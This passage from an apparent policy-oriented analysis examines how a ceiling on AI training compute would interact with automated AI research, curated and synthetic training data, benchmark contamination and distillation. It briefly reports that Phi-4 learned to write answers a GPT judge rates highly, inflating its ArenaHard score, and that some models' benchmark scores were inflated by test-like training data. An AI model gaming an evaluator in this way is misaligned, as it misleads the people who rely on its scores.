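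The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its own spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, a model would reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2029, but with the slowdown it would do so in 2033. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. If returns to compute diminish, as the data weakly suggest, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

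A ceiling would freeze training compute but not necessarily the compute used for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for m at OpenAI. If experimental compute kept growing at its old rate after training compute stopped growing, the equation implies that horizons would grow at about half their former pace. If experimental compute also stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

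The forecast depends heavily on the assumption. Training compute, experimental compute, research staff and time horizons all grew exponentially over the same years, so the historical trend cannot show which caused which. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit other models too. When they add human researchers to their model, halving compute growth cuts the growth of horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But they leave out the possibility that AI systems take over the research, and say their model would become inaccurate if that happened.

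### Automated research at fixed compute

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers while the amount of hardware stayed the same. These systems would design and test new methods, which is different from a model learning from its own outputs.

With better methods, each AI researcher needs less compute, so the same chips can run more researchers, which find further improvements. Meanwhile, the easy improvements run out. Whether progress speeds up depends on the returns to research, which Eth and Davidson define as the number of times software doubles in efficiency, or its equivalent, each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

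They illustrate this with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Suppose its efficiency doubles after two papers, which take two months, so that the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, it arrives after another month and a half, and progress is speeding up. If it takes six papers, it arrives after another three months, and progress is slowing.

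Epoch AI estimated the returns for image recognition at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raised their own estimate to between 1 and 4 to account for other kinds of software improvement and new capabilities. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because the evidence comes from years in which hardware was growing. With fixed hardware, researchers could run fewer experiments and would no longer get the easy gains that open up at each new scale. Even returns of 0.7 would allow rapid progress for a while. If the first doubling took a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year.

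#### The bottleneck objection

Critics argue that ideas need testing on real hardware, so extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. Extra researchers can make up for scarce compute if the elasticity is above 1, but compute eventually holds them back if it is below 1.

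One version of Whitfill and Wu's calculation gave 2.58, which would allow progress to accelerate. The other version, which assumed that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest models, gave about −0.10. That is effectively zero, and it means that extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments. The data are not enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that research compute is several times larger than the compute for final runs.

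A ceiling on training runs would weaken the bottleneck in the pessimistic version, where the number of useful experiments is research compute divided by the size of the largest models. At present both grow, so a company may be able to run no more large experiments than before. Under a ceiling, the largest models would stay the same size, so any growth in research compute would allow more of these experiments. A limit on the total stock of chips would not have this effect.

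#### A test with current figures

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure whether AI research is already speeding itself up. They calculate that a gain of one ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or compute. Their group includes Whitfill and Wu, so these papers are not fully independent.

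Cunningham and colleagues compare this with Anthropic's recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI tools gave engineers little measurable benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain works out at only about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. They add that the effect of each point seems to be rising.

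The threshold depends on uncertain inputs. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year. If they improve tenfold, which is Anson Ho's guess for the whole of training, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below Anthropic's figure of 9 per cent. It also assumes that a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 ECI points, based on a comparison of all models. The *Rosetta Stone* estimate, based on models of the same family, was 9 points, which raises the threshold to about 26 per cent if the other inputs stay the same. The data therefore do not clearly show whether current systems are above or below the threshold.

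Direct evidence on AI agents doing research gives less reason to expect acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which METR paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of compute, while human contributors kept finding more. The experiment was a single run on one task.

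A later paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models when AI systems can replace human researchers but leaves compute bottlenecks to future work.

#### What a ceiling would change

All these models assume that better methods lead to better AI researchers. A ceiling would interrupt that loop for a time if people could keep using stronger AI systems trained before it took effect. Those older systems would be the best AI researchers, so an improved method for training at 10^24 operations would not produce a better researcher until new systems overtook them. Ways of running the older systems with less compute could still increase their number.

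Cunningham and colleagues also consider what happens if better algorithms help only in larger runs. In an extreme version, capability equals training compute times the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. If both start at 10, capability is 100. Raising algorithmic quality to 1,000 while compute stays at 10 leaves capability at 100. Automated research could then keep finding better methods, but they would not raise capability under the ceiling.

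They offer a reason to doubt that this would last. Researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing, and under a permanent limit they would look for methods suited to small ones. Barnett expects the same change. DeepSeek's experience gives this view some support. While US export controls limited its access to the best chips, it trained V3 with 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours on the H100, a stronger chip, to train Llama 3.1-405B. But Josephson notes that the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale.

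### Limiting runs and banning research

MIRI's draft agreement restricts research on better algorithms in a separate article instead of relying on its ceiling to stop algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues still expect some progress despite the bans, and one purpose of monitoring medium-sized training runs is to let the coalition's technical body track it.

Compute monitoring would be a poor way to enforce a research ban. In Barnett's table, 24 of the 36 methods have totals below 10^22 FLOP, the draft's reporting threshold. Researchers could have developed any of those 24 without a reportable run, and many with no more than the 16 H100s that the draft allows outside monitored facilities. Barnett says that compute limits need to be combined with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

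A limit on all the compute that a research group uses would restrict more research than a ceiling on single runs. Barnett gives the example of a limit of 10^21 operations a month. The experiments behind Chinchilla scaling would have used almost nine years of that allowance, while those behind the Transformer would have used little more than a day's worth.

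## Better training data and the gap between benchmarks and usefulness

Every token takes the same number of operations in pre-training, whether or not the network learns anything from it. A compute ceiling therefore limits how much text a model can train on, but not the quality of that text. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that better text has saved more compute since 2019 than better training recipes have. But a developer who picks or writes text with benchmarks in mind can raise a model's scores by more than its usefulness. This is most visible in Microsoft's Phi models, which have several of the best scores below 10^24 operations.

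### Why better text saves compute

Much of what people publish is hard to learn from. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues examined samples of public Python code in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), the paper that introduced the first Phi model. Many files made no sense without other files, did little more than set constants, or hid their logic in poorly documented functions. A model trained on such files uses most of its training compute to predict text that teaches little about programming.

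The order of the text matters too. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) points out that a written solution to a maths problem may begin with the answer. A network learning to predict the next token then has to produce the answer before it has seen any of the reasoning. Text written by a language model is easier for another model to predict, because each token was generated from the ones before it. Style also matters. If a fact appears only in forum posts, the network learns to expect it there and is less likely to produce it when answering a user.

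### Filtering, removing duplicates and choosing a mix

Developers usually start from a large crawl of the web. They remove broken pages and duplicates, because training on a second copy takes as much compute as training on the first and improves the model less. Then they use a small classifier to pick out the best of what remains.

To filter training data for the first Phi model, Gunasekar and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the educational value of about 100,000 code samples, then trained a classifier on the ratings. The classifier cut 35 billion tokens of Python code to about 6 billion. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, a model with 350 million parameters solved 12.2 per cent after training on about 200 billion tokens of unfiltered code, counting repeated passes, and more training no longer helped. A model of the same size solved 17.7 per cent after about 75 billion tokens of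 filtered code, also counting repeats. Filtering thus produced a better model with less than half the training compute.

Repeating good text can help, even when accidental copies are removed. Abdin and colleagues compared pairs of models trained on the same number of tokens. One model in each pair trained on a fixed body of synthetic text 4 times and the other 12 times, with new web pages making up the rest. The models trained on the synthetic text 12 times did better on the knowledge test MMLU.

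A low compute limit would make it easier to be selective about training data. A compute-optimal model trained with 10^23 operations uses only about 580 billion tokens, while public collections of filtered web text contain trillions, so a developer could discard most of that text and still have enough.

The mix of training data affects a model's average score less than it affects what the model is good at. To choose a mix for Phi-4, Microsoft trained networks with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of each candidate, using about 4 × 10^22 FLOP per run. Across eight tests, the published alternatives averaged between 2.2 points below and 0.8 points above the final choice. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, they ranged from 3.7 points below to 6.9 above, and the mixes with more web text did best. Microsoft accepted a slightly lower average score to include more web text.

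### Rewriting web text

Since about 2024, developers have also used language models to rewrite web pages into clearer or denser training text. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from the data-curation company DatologyAI, this had become the main way to produce synthetic pre-training text by 2025, and the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 all reported using it or benefiting from it.

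*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of rewriting web text at a fixed training budget. The researchers trained networks with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each, normally half original web text and half rewritten, and averaged their scores on 12 tests. The best filtered web text averaged 13.8 out of 100. Turning pages into maths problems raised the average to 15.3, tables to 14.8, lists of questions and answers to 14.5, and tutorials to 14.3. Plain paraphrases in the style of Wikipedia lowered it to 13.1, so rewriting alone did not help.

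The size of the rewriting model mattered little above about a billion parameters. Text from the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 gave a score of 15.3, and text from the 27-billion-parameter version gave 14.8. The best results came from SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose training had included rewriting tasks. The tables it wrote raised the average to 17.2. Rewritten low-quality pages could also be useful, and replacing half of a high-quality training set with them raised the score from 11.8 to 13.0.

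These experiments used the same number of training tokens for every model, but most did not count the compute used for rewriting. The table includes the studies that did.

| Study | Model trained | Comparison | Result | Compute for writing the text counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion parameters | best filtered web text | 17.2 points against 13.8 | no |
| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion parameters | lightly filtered web text | same accuracy with 7.7 times fewer tokens | no |
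| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion parameters | an earlier set of rewritten text | same accuracy with 2.7 times fewer tokens | no |
| *RePro* | 1 billion parameters | extra training on the best web text | ahead in all five groups of tests | yes |
| *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* | several budgets | extra training on ordinary text | almost never ahead | yes |

The *BeyondWeb* runs, at about 9 × 10^21 operations, are the closest in size to the proposed ceilings. However, DatologyAI sells data curation. Its web baseline also had very little filtering, so the 7.7-fold saving includes gains any careful developer already has. The 2.7-fold saving is a better guide to how much improvement was left in 2025.

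*RePro* (2025) contains the fairest test of whether rewriting is worth its compute. Its baseline model trained four times on the best 28.8 billion tokens of a web collection, which took as much compute as rewriting and training together. The model trained on rewritten text still performed better. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) found that producing the synthetic text took 27 per cent of the total compute for a network with 400 million parameters, and 19 per cent for one with 1.1 billion. The advantage from synthetic text also persisted after fine-tuning.

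Rewriting takes a smaller share of compute as the student grows, because the writing model can stay small. Suppose a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrites half of the 580 billion tokens used to train a compute-optimal network with 10^23 operations. At 2 operations per parameter per token, generating the text takes about 10^21 operations, or 1 per cent of the ceiling, and reading the original pages adds a similar amount. A rule that counted synthetic data generation toward the ceiling would therefore do little to discourage rewriting.

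Not all artificial text helps. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested training on artificial tasks, such as sequences of matching brackets, before training on language. With total compute held equal, using all of it on ordinary text generally worked better, even when that meant repeating the text. A couple of the tasks helped slightly at the smallest budget.

### The Phi recipe

The Phi models were trained on "textbooks" that another model had written from scratch. The writing model starts from a seed, such as a topic or keyword. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), for example, the seeds were random keywords from a web crawl, and a model with about 7 billion parameters wrote chapters with definitions, worked examples and exercises.

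A model that receives the same request many times writes nearly the same text each time. To train phi-1, released in June 2023, Gunasekar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write almost a billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises. They got more variety by specifying different topics and audiences for the textbooks and different function names for the exercises. Together with 6 billion tokens of filtered code, the training data came to fewer than 7 billion tokens. Phi-1 had 1.3 billion parameters and went through the textbooks and code about eight times.

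Phi-1 solved 50.6 per cent of the HumanEval problems. StarCoder, an open coding model with 15.5 billion parameters, solved 33.6 per cent, or 40.8 per cent with a better prompt. The formula C = 6 × N × D gives about 4 × 10^20 FLOP for training phi-1 and about 9 × 10^22 for StarCoder, more than 200 times as much. Phi-1 also beat GPT-3.5, which had written phi-1's textbooks and scored 47 per cent. Training on the exercises made the largest difference, raising phi-1's score from 29 to 50.6 per cent.

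Later models extended the recipe beyond code:

- **Phi-1.5** (September 2023) had the same size as phi-1 and added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text on science, daily life and common sense, which grew from 20,000 chosen topics. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), the 6 billion tokens of filtered code were the only part of its training text that a model had not written.
- **Phi-3** (April 2024) trained mostly on filtered web text and then on a mixture that was mainly synthetic.
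- **Phi-4** (December 2024) has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, 40 per cent of them synthetic and another 15 per cent rewritten web text.

Abdin and colleagues made 50 types of synthetic data for Phi-4, about 400 billion tokens in all. Models turned passages from books, papers and web pages into exercises, and criticised and revised their own drafts. The team checked code with automatic tests. For questions without reliable answers, a model answered several times and the team kept the majority answer. They discarded questions that were too easy or where the answers didn't agree. Questions from people worked much better than invented ones.

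The models that wrote the synthetic training text for the Phi series were much larger than the Phi models themselves. *DataComp-LM* (2024) notes that the Phi textbooks came from OpenAI's GPT series. Abdin and colleagues name GPT-4 as the teacher of the earlier Phi models and GPT-4o as the teacher of Phi-4. GPT-4 took more than twenty times as much compute to train as Phi-4. Training compute also grew about 2,000-fold from phi-1 to Phi-4, so better text alone does not explain the rise in scores across the series.

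The strength of the model that writes synthetic training data may matter less than it seems. *BeyondWeb* compared Cosmopedia, a public collection of synthetic textbooks and stories, with simple summaries of web pages. The summaries were about as useful for training. Much of the gain from synthetic data therefore seems to come from packing more information into each token, which a small model can do, rather than from the writing model's knowledge.

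### What Phi-4's scores leave out

Phi-4's ECI score is close to GPT-4o's, but its results on individual tests are much more uneven. The table gives the scores Abdin and colleagues reported.

| Test | What it tests | Phi-4 | Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions | 56.1 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 50.6 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 80.4 | 75.6 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
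| ArenaHard | difficult user requests, graded by GPT-4 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 76.2 | 75.6 |
| PhiBench | Microsoft's own unpublished questions | 56.2 | 49.8 | 58.7 | 72.4 |
| IFEval | following exact instructions | 63.0 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA | recalling obscure facts | 3.0 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 beats its teacher on science and mathematics but trails it by 16 points on PhiBench. Microsoft's team wrote PhiBench to find weaknesses that public tests miss, with tasks such as debugging code and finding mistakes in proofs. The team also used it to choose Phi-4's data and training settings, so if anything PhiBench should favour Phi-4.

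Phi-4 scores about as high as GPT-4o on ArenaHard, which uses a model as the judge to estimate how much people would like an answer. In the last stage of post-training, Phi-4 learned to prefer whichever of two answers GPT-4o rated higher. This raised its ArenaHard score from 66.5 to 75.4, while its score on DROP, a reading test that involves some arithmetic, fell from 86.1 to 75.5. Phi-4 had partly learned to write answers that a GPT model rates highly, so its ArenaHard score is weak evidence of what people prefer.

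Abdin and colleagues think the DROP score understates what Phi-4 can do. On SimpleQA, they say the score reflects a deliberate choice to train the model to decline to answer instead of guessing. A model that guesses every time might get 6 per cent right and 94 per cent wrong. After such training it might get 3 per cent right, 3 per cent wrong and decline the rest, which is better for users but scores lower. Before post-training, Phi-4 scored higher than Qwen 2.5 14B. Training Phi-4 to decline explains the order of the small models, but not the gap to GPT-4o. Abdin and colleagues say that small models can answer only 5 to 10 per cent of these questions.

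The "Phi-4 Technical Report" accepts the model's poor IFEval result as a real weakness. Most of the synthetic data consisted of questions and reasoning, and little of it taught the model to follow detailed formatting instructions. The report also warns that Phi-4 can give long answers to simple questions, was trained mainly on single exchanges rather than longer conversations, and sometimes invents a biography when asked about a made-up name. These faults matter a lot in an assistant but hardly affect scores on a multiple-choice test.

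### Test questions in the training data

One possible reason for inflated scores is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data. The best way to measure it is to write new questions of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Their employer, Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 to write and check 1,205 new problems without help from language models. The new problems matched the old ones in number of steps and size of answers. Annotators shown four old problems and a new one picked out the new one 22 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Other annotators solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes, so the new test, GSM1k, was no harder.

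| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 5.1 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| Phi-3-mini (two versions) | 78.8 and 75.7 | 74.8 and 74.6 | 4.0 and 1.1 |
| Phi-3-medium (two versions) | 87.4 and 86.9 | 85.4 and 82.5 | 2.0 and 4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Llama 2-70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |

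Drops of two or three points could be due to chance, but every Phi model and nearly every Mistral model did worse on the new problems. The Yi, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less strongly, and the leading closed models did not show it.

The drops change how the models rank but leave most of the achievement intact. Phi-2 scores slightly higher than Llama 2-70B on the old test and four points lower on the new one. Even the lower score is remarkable, because Phi-2 took about a thirty-fifth of the training compute. The drop is smaller, at 1 to 4 points, for Phi-3-mini, which holds the record among models trained with fewer than 10^23 operations.

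Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the old questions. A model that has seen a text during training usually gives it a higher probability. Models that gave the GSM8K questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Some models with large drops showed little sign of having seen the questions. The scores of the Llemma models, whose public training data contained a few GSM8K problems, hardly dropped. Zhang and colleagues concluded that leaked questions explain only part of the drops. Developers may also have collected training data that resembled the test, or kept the version of a model that scored best on it.

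Microsoft's strongest evidence on this point is Phi-4's performance on the American Mathematics Competitions of November 2024, which took place after the company had collected the model's training data. These exams are the first stage of selection for the US Mathematical Olympiad. Phi-4 averaged more than 89 points out of 150, equivalent to about 15 correct answers out of 25, and Abdin and colleagues report that it beat much larger models. Memorised answers therefore cannot explain its high score on MATH. The result does not show that the skill extends beyond competition mathematics, which Phi-4's developers had given a lot of attention.

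Developers usually look for leaked test questions by searching the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the tests. Abdin and colleagues removed matches of 13 words, and in some cases 7, but admit that such searches miss reworded questions. Rewriting web pages does not seem to make leaks more common. Niklaus and colleagues found 735 suspect documents per billion tokens in their rewritten text and 841 in the original pages.

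### Training in the style of the test

A model can also score higher on a benchmark by training on the same kind of task, without seeing the benchmark's questions. Phi-1 is the best-documented case. Its training included exercises generated by GPT-3.5 in which the task was to write a short Python function from a description, as in HumanEval.

Gunasekar and colleagues divided the HumanEval problems by whether phi-1's training exercises contained anything similar. On the 71 problems with a close match, phi-1 solved 82 per cent and StarCoder solved 58 per cent. On the other 93, phi-1 solved 27 per cent and StarCoder solved 29 per cent. All of phi-1's lead therefore came from problems that resembled its exercises.

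Gunasekar and colleagues responded to the concern about contamination by deleting exercises similar to the test problems and training phi-1 again. Removing the closest matches left the overall score unchanged at 50.6 per cent. Removing 354,000 of the 880,000 exercises, including some only vaguely similar to a test problem, reduced it to 45.1 per cent, still ahead of StarCoder's 41.5. This is good evidence that phi-1 had not simply memorised the answers, but it does not rule out that phi-1 benefited from training on exercises in the test's format. After the heaviest pruning, phi-1 was still slightly behind StarCoder on the 48 problems that had no match in the original exercises.

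A team without access to the exercises also wrote 50 unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the models' answers. Phi-1 scored 52 per cent and StarCoder 51. Gunasekar and colleagues describe phi-1's score as significantly higher and stress that the ranking matches HumanEval, but phi-1's lead had shrunk from 17 points on HumanEval to 1. Matching StarCoder with less than a two-hundredth of the compute is still a large gain from better data, though StarCoder also learned other programming languages, and phi-1 did much worse when a request contained grammatical mistakes.

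Niklaus and colleagues found the same effect in rewritten text and call it "benchmark-format alignment". They had a model rewrite text as tables and add a question and answer about each one. Training on the result raised the score on SQuAD, which tests answering questions about a passage, by 18.7 points. Since SQuAD is one of 12 tests, this adds about 1.6 points to the average, roughly half of the total gain from the best tables. Answering questions about a document is useful in an assistant, so the gain is real, but it is little evidence of improvement on other tasks.

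### Missing knowledge

A model may also lack knowledge that few benchmarks test. Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model only on synthetic text and compared it with Phi-3-medium, which had also trained on web pages. The synthetic-only model scored 12 points higher on HumanEval and 5 points higher on MATH, but 15 points lower on TriviaQA. When rewritten web pages made up half of the training text, the gap on TriviaQA shrank to 8 points. Models trained without web text also invented more facts.

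Textbooks about chosen topics leave out most of the names, dates and minor details that people write about online. Niklaus and colleagues found a similar loss in everyday common sense. Models trained on their rewritten text scored lower than models trained on web pages on HellaSwag, which tests predicting what happens next in ordinary situations, and PIQA, which tests knowing how to do simple physical tasks. Mixing original pages back into the training data recovered much of the loss.

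Of the three explanations, missing knowledge accounts for the largest differences in the Phi results. Contamination and similar effects account for a few points on GSM1k, while Phi-4 trails GPT-4o by 36 points on SimpleQA. Part of that 36-point gap comes from Phi-4's small size, since small networks store fewer facts whatever text they are trained on.

### Small models of 2025 and 2026

The evidence on more recent small models is less direct but supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, like Phi-4 in 2024, is strong at reasoning but weaker on factual knowledge, and open models in general do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones.

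Leaked questions may now contribute less to the gap. In the GSM1k study, the largest Mistral model was the only one in its family that did not score lower on the new questions. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept the test out of that model's training data alone. They suggest that a model that reasons well enough can solve new problems of this kind whether or not it has seen the old ones. Small models of 2026 reason far better than those of 2024, so their scores would probably drop little on a rewritten school maths test, though they could still drop on harder tests.

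High scores from models trained with fewer than 10^24 operations, such as Qwen 3.5 Flash's 145, are therefore better evidence of skill at well-defined problems than of general usefulness. Such a model would be nearly as good as a larger one with the same score for a maths exercise or a short program, but the gap would be wider for questions about obscure subjects without a search engine, or for long documents in an exact format.

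## Learning from a stronger model

Distillation lets a model trained with little compute acquire abilities that took far more compute to develop. In early 2025 DeepSeek took an existing model with 32 billion parameters and trained it on text written by R1, its reasoning model. The trained model solved 73 per cent of the problems on a hard mathematics exam. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning, without text from R1, it solved 47 per cent. The scores of today's small models therefore partly reflect the compute used to train larger ones, and what developers could achieve under a compute limit would depend on which larger models they could still use for distillation.

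### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In ordinary pre-training, the network's target is the one token that comes next in the text. The classic form of distillation adds a second target, the teacher's probabilities for every token that could have come next. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), an influential early paper on the method, combined the two targets in a weighted average. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study mostly by Apple researchers, use the same idea for language models. Apart from a small term that keeps training stable, their loss for each token is:

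loss = (1 − λ) × [−ln q(next)] + λ × τ² × [−Σ p(a) ln q(a)]

Here q(a) is the student's probability for token a, p(a) is the teacher's, and "next" is the token that actually follows. The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The first bracket is the ordinary pre-training loss, and the second is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each part counts.

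The teacher's probabilities carry more information than a single answer. Suppose a sentence begins "The child drank a glass of", and the teacher gives "milk" 70 per cent, "juice" 20 per cent and "water" 10 per cent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) uses this split to illustrate the method. The table compares three possible students.

| Student's probabilities for milk, juice, water | Loss when the target is "milk" | Loss when the target is the teacher's probabilities |
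|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 70%, 10%, 20% | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.02 | 1.40 |

If the target is the single word "milk", the first two students score equally well and the overconfident third scores best. The student that has learned the right proportions, including that juice is more likely than water, scores best only when the target is the teacher's probabilities. A student could also learn the proportions from many single answers, but it would need about 400 answers to this one sentence to estimate the 20 per cent with a standard error of 2 percentage points. Researchers call the extra information in the probabilities of the less likely answers "dark knowledge".

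A temperature τ above 1 brings out this information. The student and teacher both divide their raw scores by τ before converting them into probabilities, which makes unlikely tokens count for more. At τ = 2, the teacher's 70, 20 and 10 per cent become about 52, 28 and 20. A higher temperature also weakens this target's effect on the weights, which the factor τ² corrects. For language models, Busbridge and colleagues got the best students at τ = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Using the teacher's probabilities alone (λ = 1) worked about as well as the best mixture.

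This method needs access to the teacher's probabilities. Anyone with the teacher's weights can calculate them, but companies that sell access to a closed model generally show customers only the finished text.

### Training on the teacher's answers

A developer who lacks the teacher's output probabilities can still send it a large set of questions, record its answers, and fine-tune the student on those answers as if people had written them. In early 2023 several groups claimed that small open models trained this way were nearly as good as ChatGPT.

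Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested the claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared these models' answers to 255 requests with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70 per cent of the imitation models' answers as equal or better.

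The imitation models, however, did no better than their base models on benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and coding, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data did not help, while a larger base model did. The imitation models had learned to write confident, well-organised answers like ChatGPT's, and crowd workers often missed the factual errors in them.

Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of one factual benchmark. Student models trained only on those improved sharply on that benchmark and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. Imitation thus taught the students little beyond what the data covered. Gudibande and colleagues thought that matching ChatGPT in general would take a far larger and more varied dataset, closer in size to a pre-training set.

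### The students of DeepSeek-R1

With reasoning models, developers can train a student on the teacher's working as well as its answers. DeepSeek's R1, for example, writes out its working before it answers, checks it and goes back when something looks wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company generated 800,000 samples with R1 and fine-tuned six open models from Alibaba and Meta on them, going through the data two or three times and using no reinforcement learning.

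| Model | Training in reasoning | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B student | R1's text | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B student | R1's text | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B without a teacher | reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 14B student | R1's text | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
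| Qwen 7B student | R1's text | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | R1's text | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | none | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

AIME is an American school mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond consists of hard science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. DeepSeek reports that the R1 students outperform the ordinary assistant versions of the same base models. The published figures allow only a rough check of this, at 7 billion parameters. Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, an assistant from the previous generation, scored 7.9 per cent on AIME 2024, while the R1 student scored 55.5 per cent.

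The small students picked up mathematical skill more easily than knowledge. The smallest scores three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but well below it in science and programming. The 32-billion-parameter student scores 7 points below its teacher on AIME and 9 points below on GPQA. DeepSeek reports the students' results only on reasoning tests like these, so it is unclear whether they improved at recalling facts or following instructions. The findings of the 2023 study suggest they would have gained little in either.

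Training the students took far less compute than training the teacher. R1's samples were at most 32,768 tokens long, so the set contains at most 26 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter network on three passes through the set takes at most about 1.5 × 10^22 operations. R1's own post-training, including work on a precursor called R1-Zero, took about 147,000 hours on H800 chips, or about 2.6 × 10^23 operations if the chips ran at half their peak speed. MIRI's proposed post-training limit of 10^23 operations would therefore probably have prevented DeepSeek from making R1, but not from making its students once R1 existed.

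Reinforcement learning without a teacher took more compute and produced a weaker model. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter base model this way for over 10,000 steps with 512 attempts per step, more than 5 million attempts in all. If the attempts were about as long as R1's samples, this training took roughly three to four times as many operations as fine-tuning the student.

DeepSeek's success is consistent with the 2023 study. DeepSeek used much more text: even if its samples averaged only 1,000 tokens, they would total five times the largest imitation set of 2023. The text also included reasoning, the base models were better, and the tests covered the kind of problem the teacher was best at. All of these differences probably helped, but DeepSeek did not test them separately.

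Comparing students' scores from single runs could easily mislead. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested the 1.5-billion-parameter student 16 times, each with a different random seed, the number that determines which answers the model happens to sample. The student's AIME 2024 score ranged from 18.3 to 36.7 per cent and averaged about 28, close to DeepSeek's figure.

In two of the reruns, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 70.0 and 75.0 per cent on AIME 2024 but only about 50 per cent on AIME 2025, which was held after DeepSeek released the student. R1's score fell much less, from 79.8 to 75 per cent. Questions from the 2024 exam could have leaked into the base model's training text, but the gap may also mean that the students learned R1's approach to familiar problems better than its ability to solve new ones. Each year's exam has only 30 questions, so the evidence is suggestive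 at best.

### Correcting the student's own text

A student that learns only from the teacher's writing is never trained on its own mistakes. When it later answers questions, an early error can lead it into a situation that the teacher's text never covered. On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on its own answers. The teacher calculates its probabilities for the next token at every position in an answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, including at positions after a mistake.

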